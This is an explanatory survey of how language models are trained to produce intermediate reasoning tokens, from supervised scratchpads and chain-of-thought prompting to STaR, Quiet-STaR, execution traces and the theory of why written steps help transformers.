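# How language models learn to produce intermediate reasoning tokens: from supervised scratchpads to Quiet-STaR and its successors

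## What are reasoning tokens, and what has to be learned?

A language model estimates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. Reasoning tokens are any tokens a model produces between its input and the output it is meant to produce. If someone asks a chatbot how many apples are left, the reasoning tokens are everything the model writes before the number. According to Raschka's *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* (2026), almost all current language models reason before they answer or offer a mode in which they do.

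Researchers had to work out how to train models to produce intermediate reasoning tokens well. Over time they have done this with less and less human-written reasoning, and the subject can be organized around that shift.

### One token at a time

A language model writes by repetition. It takes in the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Each round of computation is a forward pass. In a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all of today's language models, the text goes through a stack of layers, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on information from the positions before it. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one before the next token appears. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*,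 suggested that this is part of the reason why the large models of the time failed at long sums. (Some newer models run the same layers several times, which, as Raschka notes, adds hidden computation before each token.)

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model must work out how many apples the cafeteria has now. If it has to start with the answer, it must do both the subtraction and the addition inside the network before it produces the first digit. In the paper's illustration, the model wrongly answers 27.

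Now suppose the model first writes "23 - 20 = 3". The forward pass that produces the 3 only has to subtract. The 3 then becomes part of the input to every later pass, and attention can read it just as it reads the numbers in the question. The pass that produces the final 9 only has to add 3 and 6. The text now serves as working memory, and the model can use more passes on a longer problem by writing more text.

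### Asking for reasoning and training for it

One way to get a model to write useful intermediate steps is to prompt it. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples before each question and, without changing the model, raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples with the single sentence "Let's think step by step", which raised an OpenAI model's score on the same problems from 10.4% to 40.7%. Step-by-step reasoning in natural language has since been called "chain of thought", whether it comes from a prompt or from training.

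Prompting can only draw out what is already in the model, so doing better requires changing the model's parameters (also called weights), the adjustable numbers that make up the network. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, prompting helped only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right even with worked examples in the prompt.

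That happens in stages. In pretraining, the model goes through an enormous body of text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really come next receive higher probability. The quantity it raises is the log-likelihood of the text,

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about −0.69 to the sum. At 0.9 it adds about −0.11, and a perfect prediction adds zero. The sum changes smoothly as the weights change, so the optimiser can calculate for every weight which direction would improve it. That set of directions is the gradient, and training consists of very many small steps along it.

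A model that has been through only this stage is a base model. Fine-tuning continues in the same way on a smaller, chosen set of texts. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own outputs, a rule scores them, and the optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more probable. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to think before they answer.

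### Three levels of supervision

How much the model has to find for itself depends on what the training data contain.

**Worked steps.** The most supervision comes from a written solution, called a trace. For the apple problem, the trace is 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. The training signal is the log-likelihood of each token in the trace, so there is a correct next token at every point. The trace already breaks the problem into steps, and the model has to learn to carry out each step, including with new numbers. The scratchpads that Nye and colleagues used to teach addition are traces of this kind.

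People wrote the early traces. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) assembled about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written solutions. About a third were practice questions for exams such as the GMAT, and crowdworkers wrote the rest as variations on them. The standard networks of the day, trained to write the solution and then pick an option, scored between 20% and 21%, when guessing among the five options would give 20%. Ling and colleagues reached 36.4% with a model that composed a hidden program of arithmetic operations and used it to compute the numbers in the solution. Most of the problems it solved took one or two operations. Good traces were therefore not enough for a network that could not do the arithmetic, but they were still necessary, because the program-writing model failed to learn the task at all without the written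 solutions to guide it.

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) did something similar for common sense in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. Their questions came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with questions such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. Crowdworkers saw each question with its correct answer and wrote a sentence explaining why it was right. Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned one language model to write such explanations from the question and its options alone, then gave its output to a second model, which chose the answer. Accuracy on the development questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. When the second model was trained and tested with the human explanations instead, it reached 89.8%, but that figure is inflated because the crowdworkers knew the answer and 58% of their explanations contained it.

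*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) describes several limits of paying people to write out their reasoning. This is expensive and hard to scale, the quality depends on the annotators, and their sentences differ from what the model would have written. It also offers no clear path to problems the annotators cannot solve. A script can write the traces instead, but only for tasks with a known general procedure, such as long addition.

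**Answers only.** The data contain the apple question and the answer, 9, but no reasoning steps. The model generates its own reasoning (a rationale) before answering, and the training signal is whether the final answer is right. The model has to discover how to split up the problem, what to write down and in what order. STaR works at this level, and so does most of the reinforcement learning behind current reasoning models. Question-and-answer pairs are much easier to collect than traces, but they still need a source, and they cover only the kinds of problem that someone thought to include.

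**Ordinary text.** A model can also learn to reason from text that poses no question. For example, a web page might mention that the cafeteria opened with 23 apples, that lunch used up 20, that a delivery brought 6 and that the cook then counted 9. Nobody has marked this as an arithmetic problem, but a model that worked out the sum just before the last number would find the 9 much easier to predict. Reasoning inserted at such a point is called a thought, and the training signal is how much more probable it makes the actual text that follows. In Quiet-STaR this is the only supervision. The model has to learn both what to write and where a thought is useful, since most words in most texts need none. The advantage is that training data is plentiful, because almost any text can be used.

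### Why there is no easy training signal

When the training data includes reasoning traces, a model can be trained to reason in the same way it is trained to predict text. Training without traces creates three problems.

A reasoning token has no correct label. A model can reach the answer of 9 apples by subtracting 20 from 23 and then adding 6, by adding first to get 29 and then subtracting 20, or by writing a chatty paragraph that includes the calculation. Faulty reasoning can also produce the right answer. When Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought with correct answers, they found two that were correct by coincidence. In principle, one could add up the probability of the answer over every rationale that might precede it (the marginal likelihood), but there are far too many rationales to do this in practice.

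Sampling is the next obstacle, because the model must pick definite tokens to write a rationale. When an optimiser changes a weight slightly, the model either picks the same token or jumps to a different one, so the choice provides no useful gradient. Pretraining depends on the score changing smoothly with the weights, and every sampled token interrupts that smooth dependence.

Reinforcement learning gets around the break. It starts from a reward, a number that says how good an output was. With known answers the simplest reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, and *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) still defines it in exactly this way. Training then tries to raise the average reward,

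$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(\hat r, \hat y) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y)\big],$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the known answer, $\hat r$ and $\hat y$ the rationale and answer that the model samples, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they do not. For one question, $J$ is just the chance that the model gets it right. A standard piece of calculus turns the slope of this average into something one can estimate from samples, the policy gradient:

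$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{(\hat r, \hat y) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat r, \hat y \mid x)\big].$$

The gradient on the right is that of the log-probability of tokens the model has already written. This log-probability is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the sampling step. The model makes several attempts, and the optimiser makes each one more probable in proportion to its reward. If one of four attempts at the apple problem ends in 9, the update raises the probability of every token in that attempt, and the other three attempts contribute nothing. The update gives the same weight to the line that did the subtraction as to any filler around it, so it takes many samples for the useful lines to gain more probability than the filler.

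If no attempt succeeds, every term in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries, and gets eight tries, has less than a 1% chance of earning any reward on it. Ling and colleagues faced this problem in 2017, when a program sampled at random was unlikely to produce the right output. They used the written solutions as milestones to narrow the search. The simple version of STaR stops improving once the model can solve no new problems in its training set. These methods therefore depend on pretraining to produce a model that already writes something useful now and then.

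A reward based on ordinary text is less brittle because almost any thought changes the log-likelihood of the following text at least slightly, so there is nearly always a difference between thoughts to learn from. But a pretrained model has never seen thoughts interrupting its text, and Zelikman and colleagues point out in *Quiet-STaR* that these thoughts initially make its predictions worse. Early in training, the optimiser therefore mostly reinforces thoughts that are only slightly less harmful than the others.

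## How does supervised scratchpad training work?

In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models on worked steps for long addition and other calculations that the large models of the time failed at. Without changing the transformer architecture, they trained the model to write these steps in a marked section, called the scratchpad, between the question and the answer.

### The target for 29 + 57

Their example uses the grade-school method for adding 29 and 57. The input is the sum itself, with spaces between the digits so that each digit is a separate token. After a marker that opens the scratchpad, the model learns to write four lines:

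| Line | What it records |
|---|---|
| `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | Both numbers, with no result yet and a carry of 0 |
| `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | 9 + 7 = 16, so 6 goes after the comma and the carry becomes 1. The 9 and the 7 drop out |
| `, 8 6 C: 0` | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so 8 goes in front of the 6. No digits remain and the carry is 0 |
| `0 8 6` | The last carry, 0, goes in front of the result |

A second marker closes the scratchpad, and the answer follows: 8 6.

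Each line of the scratchpad contains the digits still to add, the result so far and the carry, which is all the model needs to write the next line. To add two eight-digit numbers, the model repeats the same small operation eight times.

The training itself is ordinary next-token prediction. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the scratchpad and $y$ the answer, the optimiser minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(z, y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}) \; - \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t}).$$

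The formula weights each token of the working and the answer equally. For 29 + 57, the working has 23 symbols and the answer has two, so the model mostly learns how to do the working from this example. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. At test time, it receives only the question and has to continue from the working it has generated, including any mistakes.

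### Sums and polynomials

For addition, Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters, with scratchpads, on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. They trained a comparison group on sums with only the answers. Above a certain size, the scratchpad models could do the sums, while even the largest direct-answer model could not. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, longer than any in training, the direct-answer models failed completely and the scratchpad models got steadily better with size. The scratchpad models had apparently learned a step that they could repeat a few more times than they had practised, though later work found limits to this.

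The polynomial task was to evaluate expressions such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. In the scratchpad, the model writes the value of each term on its own line (−7, 7 and 5), then adds them up. With four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, using a scratchpad raised a 137-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1%. For an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 polynomials, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. The fine-tuned model still got about half the answers wrong, perhaps because it had to compute a power and a multiplication in a single line.

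### Running a program on paper

Nye and colleagues considered it a weakness that someone has to design a new scratchpad for every new kind of problem. To avoid this, they taught the model to execute computer programs, since a program can express any algorithm. The Python interpreter can generate the steps as an execution trace, which lists each line of code as it runs and the value of every variable at that point.

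One of the small test programs takes the number 8, sets a counter to 2, and doubles the number each time the counter goes down by one. In the trace, the number goes from 8 to 16 to 32 and the counter from 2 to 1 to 0. A model that answers directly has to produce 32 from the code alone.

On artificial programs like this one, the 137-billion-parameter model got 20% right after fine-tuning on direct answers and 41.5% after fine-tuning on traces. With examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, it got 11% right with direct answers and 26.5% with traces. The 26.5% includes answers that gave the final value the wrong variable name, a mistake the model made so often that it would have scored about zero if they had been marked wrong.

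Programs written by people were harder. MBPP is a collection of 1,000 short Python problems, each with a solution and three test inputs. A model solved a task only if it correctly predicted the output for all three inputs.

| Training data | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| 374 MBPP tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| With 17,000 model-written programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| As above, plus 9 million single lines of code | – | 23.4% |
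| As above, plus traces from CodeNet instead | – | 25.2% |
| As above, plus both | – | 26.6% |

With little training data, the scratchpad did worse than predicting outputs directly when the model had to get all three of a program's inputs right, though it was slightly more accurate on single inputs (24.6% against 22.0%). To get more data, Nye and colleagues had the model write 80 programs for each training task, discarded those that crashed and ran the rest through the interpreter. Many of these programs did not solve their task, but they were still useful for training because the interpreter correctly traced what they did. Human submissions to coding problems, from the CodeNet dataset, supplied another 670,904 traces. The best model reproduced 42% of all test traces exactly.

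### Why extra data helped tracing and hurt direct answers

Nye and colleagues measured this split but didn't test what caused it. A likely reason is that a trace breaks a program into pieces that recur in other programs. A line that adds 1 to a counter does the same thing in a good program as in a bad one, so a model can learn several reusable things from each trace, while an input-output pair only shows what the whole program does. Eighty attempts at one task may also look very similar but give different outputs, and the direct-answer data doesn't show which line caused the difference. Nye and colleagues suggested in the abstract of a 2022 workshop version that the steps add learning signal and make each prediction easier.

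Learning theory now supports part of this. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran studied an idealised learner that must identify an unknown rule for producing the next token. The rule is applied $T$ times to reach the answer. If the training examples show only the answers, the number needed can grow in proportion to $T$, or at almost any slower rate, depending on the family of possible rules. If they show every step, the number does not depend on $T$, provided that the family has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how varied its rules are.

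How much a single worked example is worth depends on how quickly the steps expose a wrong rule. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measured this by taking the rules that give wrong answers on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs and finding the one that is hardest to tell from the true rule:

$$\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon) = \min_{\text{such rules}} \; -\log \Pr[\text{same steps and same answer as the true rule}].$$

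The number of examples needed then scales as $d/\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)$ instead of the usual $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ measures the size of the family. Suppose a program adds up a bill and reports whether it exceeds $100. A faulty rule gets the total wrong on half of all bills but the yes-or-no answer wrong on only 1%. A learner that sees only the answers needs about a hundred bills to detect the error. If it also sees the totals, $\mathcal{I}$ is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and a couple of bills are enough.

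Neither theory predicts that direct answering should get worse with more data. Both assume that the training examples come from the same source as the test, so the drop may have occurred because a model wrote the extra programs while people wrote the MBPP test programs. The drop also amounts to only about eleven of the 212 test tasks, and it doesn't always occur. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, repeated the comparison with about 300,000 functions and Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. On CruxEval, a test of predicting what short Python functions return, fine-tuning on direct answers raised the score from 37.8% to 49.3%. Fine-tuning on traces in the 2021 format instead raised it to 78.7%.

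### Learning from the steps or writing them?

A scratchpad model trains on more information than a direct-answer model and generates more tokens at test time. To separate these two advantages, Nye and colleagues took addition models that had finished scratchpad training and trained them further to answer directly. These models did no significantly better than models that had never been trained on scratchpads. The extra information in training could not explain the improvement by itself, and the model had to write out the steps to benefit from them.

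That conclusion holds for an abrupt switch from full working to none. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed the steps gradually. They began with a model that wrote out long multiplication, deleted the first few tokens of the working, trained the model to work without them, and repeated this until only the answer was left. GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, then multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing out any working. The same model trained only on answers from the start got 29% of four-digit products right and no nine-digit ones. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), which examines the inner workings of a model trained by gradual removal, attributes the difference to links between distant digits. That model had learned to compute these links, which ordinary training does not encourage.

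So training on worked steps can teach a network something that it keeps after the steps are removed. But the benefit was smaller on word problems. Deng and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 51% on GSM8K when the steps were gradually removed during training, compared with 38% when it was trained without steps and 68% when it wrote them out.

### Four reasons, and a problem with one of them

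Nye and colleagues gave four reasons why a scratchpad should help. Two of them are that the model can do more computation on harder problems and can use the text as working memory, as we saw in the apple problem. Theorists have since made both ideas more precise. People can also read the scratchpad to see where a calculation went wrong and improve the format, which the researchers found useful in their own work.

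Finally, *Show Your Work* argues that a scratchpad stops small errors from building up. A quantity passed from layer to layer can drift slightly each time. Writing it down removes the drift, because a written digit is either a 7 or an 8.

A scratchpad also makes a wrong digit permanent, since every later line builds on it. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained one model to predict a program's state a line at a time. It got 96.3% of individual states entirely right but only 73.3% of final outputs, with an average of about eight lines per program. Independent errors would give almost exactly that result, since 0.963 to the power of 8.3 is 0.73. In Rahmani (2026), *Debugging code world models*, a model had to follow a long series of swaps among five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it miscopied a command and then correctly executed the miscopied version. When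 Rahmani supplied the correct command each time, the model was still 90% accurate at 128 steps.

### What it costs

Someone has to know the algorithm to write the intermediate steps used in training. An interpreter can generate those steps for programs, but not for word problems or questions about contracts.

Traces can exceed the number of tokens a model is able to generate. The 2021 model could generate at most 512, so Nye and colleagues tested only the 212 of 500 MBPP tasks whose traces fit, and their 26.6% score applies only to those tasks. Longer limits have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. When Rahmani gave a current model 8,000 tokens on HumanEval, another set of short programs, nearly half of its failures were traces that reached the limit before finishing.

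The format matters a great deal, and people still choose it by trial and error. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues got 64.5% on MBPP functions with nested loops using the original format, which repeats every variable after every line, and 77.4% using a format that lists only the variables that changed. Breaking the work into smaller steps doesn't help if the smallest step is still too hard. Most of their models' errors on CruxEval came from picking characters out of strings, which is difficult for a model that reads multi-character tokens, or from basic string operations such as checking whether a text is in title case.

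The skill is also fairly narrow. After trace training, Nye and colleagues' model solved 54% of MBPP problems when asked to write programs, down from 62%. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues avoided this loss by mixing traces into other training data, but found no conclusive improvement in writing code.

Meta has nevertheless applied the idea at a much larger scale. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, traced over 120 million Python functions and used the traces in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and final tuning. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model scored 58.1% on CruxEval when it predicted the return value directly in the trace format, and 87.7% when it wrote the full trace. It scored 94.3% with free-form reasoning in English, which it had practised through reinforcement learning, but used 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a trace.

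### Notes in the middle of the text

A model writes a scratchpad after reading the whole question, so in a long story or program, the fact that a step needs may be hundreds of tokens back. *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes* (Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-2 to write its steps while reading. The training texts had notes already inserted at the right places, and the loss was again the ordinary language-modeling loss. At test time, the model reads the input token by token. Whenever its most probable next token is one that opens a note, it writes the note into the text at that point and continues reading.

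For example, a story might state that Mary has the ball and that the ball is inside the box. The model stops there to generate a question about who has the box, along with the answer that Mary does. When the story later states that the key is inside the box, the model needs only one more step to infer that Mary has the key.

Lanchantin and colleagues trained on questions that combine one or two facts and tested on questions that combine four. Direct answering got 37.4% right, a scratchpad 94.2% and notes 97.8%. On programs of 101 to 200 statements, notes got 85.0%, direct answering 24.4% and the scratchpad 11.6%. The scratchpad fell so far behind notes mainly because it had to copy out the program and overran GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, while a note only adds the new value beside the line that changed it.

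They also ran a harsher version of the 2021 control, training a model with notes and then preventing it from writing any during testing. On programs of up to 100 statements, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 21.3%, less than half that of a model trained without notes. They attributed the drop to the mismatch between training and testing, since the model had learned to rely on the notes.

Only some of the training examples need notes. On the stories, models trained with notes in 1% of the examples already did better than models that answered directly, and the benefit levelled off at about 25%. In one experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model only on final questions and answers, with no written notes. The model generated its own questions partway through the story, and after further training on its own notes it answered 85.8% of the four-fact questions correctly, up from 57.9%.

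### Doing without the worked steps

At the end of their paper, Nye and colleagues proposed training without example traces. The model would be free to write anything in the scratchpad, and reinforcement learning would reward it for a correct answer, with the reward inversely proportional to the number of scratchpad tokens. They did not try it. Taken literally, this rule can favor guessing over reasoning. A model that guesses after one token and is right a tenth of the time receives an average reward of 0.1, while one that is always right after fifty tokens receives 0.02. A workable version would need a gentler penalty for length.

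Some recent work combines supervised training with reinforcement learning. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), the model first learns from about 80 million execution traces that another model has rewritten in plain English, and is then rewarded through reinforcement learning for predicting a program's output correctly. The 2021 proposal by Nye and colleagues was more ambitious because it had no traces to start from. They hoped that using a scratchpad would become a transferable skill, so that a model that had worked out long addition for itself could use a scratchpad again to evaluate a polynomial.

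## Why do intermediate tokens help a transformer?

The scratchpad experiments don't settle why writing steps helps, but theorists have three explanations. Intermediate tokens may let a transformer compute things it otherwise could not. Labels on those tokens may let training find a solution it would otherwise miss. Writing steps may also let a model connect facts that did not appear together in its training text. All three explanations can be true at once, but they hold for different tasks.

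### Serial computation

Suppose there are five cups in a row with a ball under one of them, and a written list of how the cups are shuffled. A person would find the ball by following the list in order. A transformer that answers immediately has the same number of layers whether the list has ten shuffles or ten thousand.

Complexity theorists describe this limit with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can solve using a fixed number of levels, whatever the input size, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input (like $n^2$ or $n^3$). According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰. If a widely held conjecture is right, the cup problem lies outside TC⁰.

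Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of intermediate tokens it writes for an input of length $n$:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cup problem |
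| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

These results follow from a pair of bounds. If $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ intermediate tokens, then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The right side is the set it can solve with about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the left half by constructing a transformer that writes one token for each move of the machine. Each token records the machine's state, what it wrote and which way it moved. The transformer adds up the past movements to compute the machine's position on its tape, and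 uses attention to retrieve the symbol stored there.

A logarithmic number of tokens adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where it would help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that there are so few possible chains that a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel. For an input of a thousand tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about ten, and ten binary tokens can form only 1,024 different chains.

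The proofs assume somewhat idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the length. Their constructions also use attention that divides its weight evenly among the positions it selects, a mask that stops each position from attending to itself, and a slightly generalised normalisation step. The upper bounds hold without these last three assumptions. Li and colleagues kept the precision constant and showed that a transformer can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates using $T$ intermediate tokens, one per gate. However, they allowed a different network for each input length, so they did not show that a single model works at every length.

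Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem. One group learned to write out the arrangement after every shuffle. Another was trained on the same labels, predicting each arrangement at the position of the corresponding shuffle in the input, but could not write the arrangements down and read them back. Only the models that wrote the steps solved the task well. Accuracy without written steps mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions, so the extra information in the labels was not enough for this task.

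Expressive power doesn't explain everything in the scratchpad experiments, though. Fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can add and multiply long numbers, so a suitable fixed-depth transformer should not need a scratchpad for addition. But a solution that a network can represent can still be hard to learn. Deng and colleagues' multiplication model, for example, ended up needing no written working but could not learn the task from answers alone.

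### Parity and the value of labelled steps

The standard example of a problem that is easy to compute but hard to learn is parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. One way to solve it is to keep a running parity, where 1 means odd and 0 means even:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last entry is 0, so the number of ones is even. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit.

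Now suppose that only some positions count, and the model has to work out which ones from examples. If positions 1, 3 and 4 count, the answer for this string is "odd". A model that has found positions 1 and 3 but missed 4 will be right on exactly half of all strings, the same as a model that has found none. Finding more of the positions doesn't improve the score until the model has found them all.

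The examples do contain enough information. As Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out, Gaussian elimination (the textbook way to solve simultaneous equations) can recover the positions from about as many examples as there are bits. But it has to combine individual examples, and gradient descent sees only an average over them. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, and for a set $\mathcal{H}$ of such rules this gives

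$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gradient}) \le \frac{F^2}{|\mathcal{H}|},$$

where the variance measures how much the gradient depends on which rule is the true one, and $F$ bounds the size of the model's gradients. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose 32 positions out of 64. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever positions count, and tiny numerical errors can hide the difference.

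Labels for the intermediate steps break this search into 31 small ones. Suppose the first label is the parity of two of the relevant bits. There are 2,016 pairs among 64 bits. The right pair matches the label every time and any other pair only half the time, so a modest number of examples is enough to identify it. Each later label also combines two values that are already available, and each search gives a usable gradient.

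Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved this in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. The number of training updates needed grows polynomially with the number of bits when intermediate labels are provided, and exponentially when they are not. They extended the polynomial result to every problem in P. Their proof is for recurrent networks, an older design, but they saw the same gap in a transformer the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model. It learned a 32-bit version of the task easily with the labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million steps. The exponential result covers only gradient descent on the full data, and they note that networks trained on random samples can learn parity from specially constructed starting weights.

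Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single gradient update if it trains on the correct intermediate values. But they built much of the solution into the network, which could already combine two bits and only had to learn which positions to combine. Their experiments are more informative about the cause. In one, the input had 64 bits, 32 of which determined the answer. A model that ran 31 times on its own output before answering, but received a label only for the final answer, learned nothing, even though it had enough serial computation to solve the task. The same architecture solved the task when it trained on the intermediate labels with teacher forcing.

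*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes the opposite experiment, in which four-layer transformers received running labels but wrote no chain. They solved parity in 15 of 18 training runs, so labels without written steps were usually enough for that task, though not for the cup problem. Models trained with a written chain had perfect accuracy on parity at every length from 8 to 256, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. These models depended on tokens that the task did not require, much as Lanchantin and colleagues' models depended on their notes.

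A model can also learn from written steps that are later removed. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a parity curriculum that starts with every step visible and removes steps in growing batches. The trained network combines pairs of bits in one layer, pairs of pairs in the next, and so on, which lets it answer in a single pass. This gives a theoretical account of how gradual removal could work in models like Deng and colleagues' multiplication model.

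### Problems with no local clues

Parity is an extreme case, and Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, proposed a measure that applies to other tasks. The globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that a learner must consider together to get any useful clue about the answer. The learner also gets to know how often each token occurs in the input. Formally, it is the smallest size of a set of positions $S$ for which

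$$I(X[S], \hat{P}_X; Y) \ge n^{-c}$$

for some constant $c$. Here $X[S]$ stands for the tokens at those positions, $\hat{P}_X$ for the token counts, $Y$ for the answer and $I$ for mutual information, which is zero when the tokens and counts reveal nothing about the answer. If $k$ positions count in a parity problem, and they make up at most half of the string, the globality degree is $k$.

Their main example is a jumbled list of connections between points. The connections form either one large loop or two loops half its size, and the model must decide whether two marked points are in the same loop. If each small loop has $n$ points, any $n-1$ connections look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $n$. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training iterations once $n$ reached 7.

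A scratchpad can lower the degree because each step needs to look at only a few tokens. For parity, writing the running value brings it down to 2. For the loops, a scratchpad that starts at one marked point and writes each next point in turn brings it down to 3. With this scratchpad, transformers learned the loop task easily. (They failed on paths longer than those in training, and Abbe and colleagues had to design a different scratchpad format for that.)

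Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance exactly when the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved only that training fails on one high-globality task, a variant with three loops, under technical assumptions about the gradient descent. The proof also covers a model that can write a long scratchpad but is given no labels for its tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable weights exist for a scratchpad of polynomial length, but gradient descent doesn't find them here. Because the proof of failure concerns a network that starts from random weights, we can conclude little from it about a pretrained model that can already follow connections.

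### Facts that never appear together

Intermediate tokens also help a model connect facts that rarely appear together in its pretraining texts. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Articles about France name the capital, and articles about Paris describe its climate, but an article about France may not mention the weather in Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections it has seen often instead of one it has seldom or never seen.

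The same applies to probabilities. Suppose that rain causes traffic jams on 90% of rainy days, and that people are late for work 80% of the time when there is a jam and 10% when there isn't. If rain affects lateness only through traffic, the chance of being late on a rainy day is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73.$$

A model that has read about rain and traffic jams, and about traffic jams and lateness, has the information it needs for this calculation. If it has never read about rain and lateness together, it can base a direct estimate on little except how often people are late in general.

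Prystawski and colleagues tested this with data generated from ten artificial Bayes nets, networks in which some variables influence others with known probabilities. Each network had 100 yes-or-no variables linked at random and produced a million training samples. A sample listed the values of a small neighbourhood of linked variables, in random order and with some missing. In each network, 25 pairs of strongly related but not directly linked variables never appeared in the same sample. The researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on these samples.

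The researchers then gave the model the value of one variable from such a pair and measured how well it estimated the probability of the other. The model either answered directly or first listed other variables without being told which to include, with the result averaged over ten attempts. Listing other variables first gave clearly better estimates, about as good as when the model followed a list of intermediate variables that the researchers had chosen. Listing irrelevant variables didn't help.

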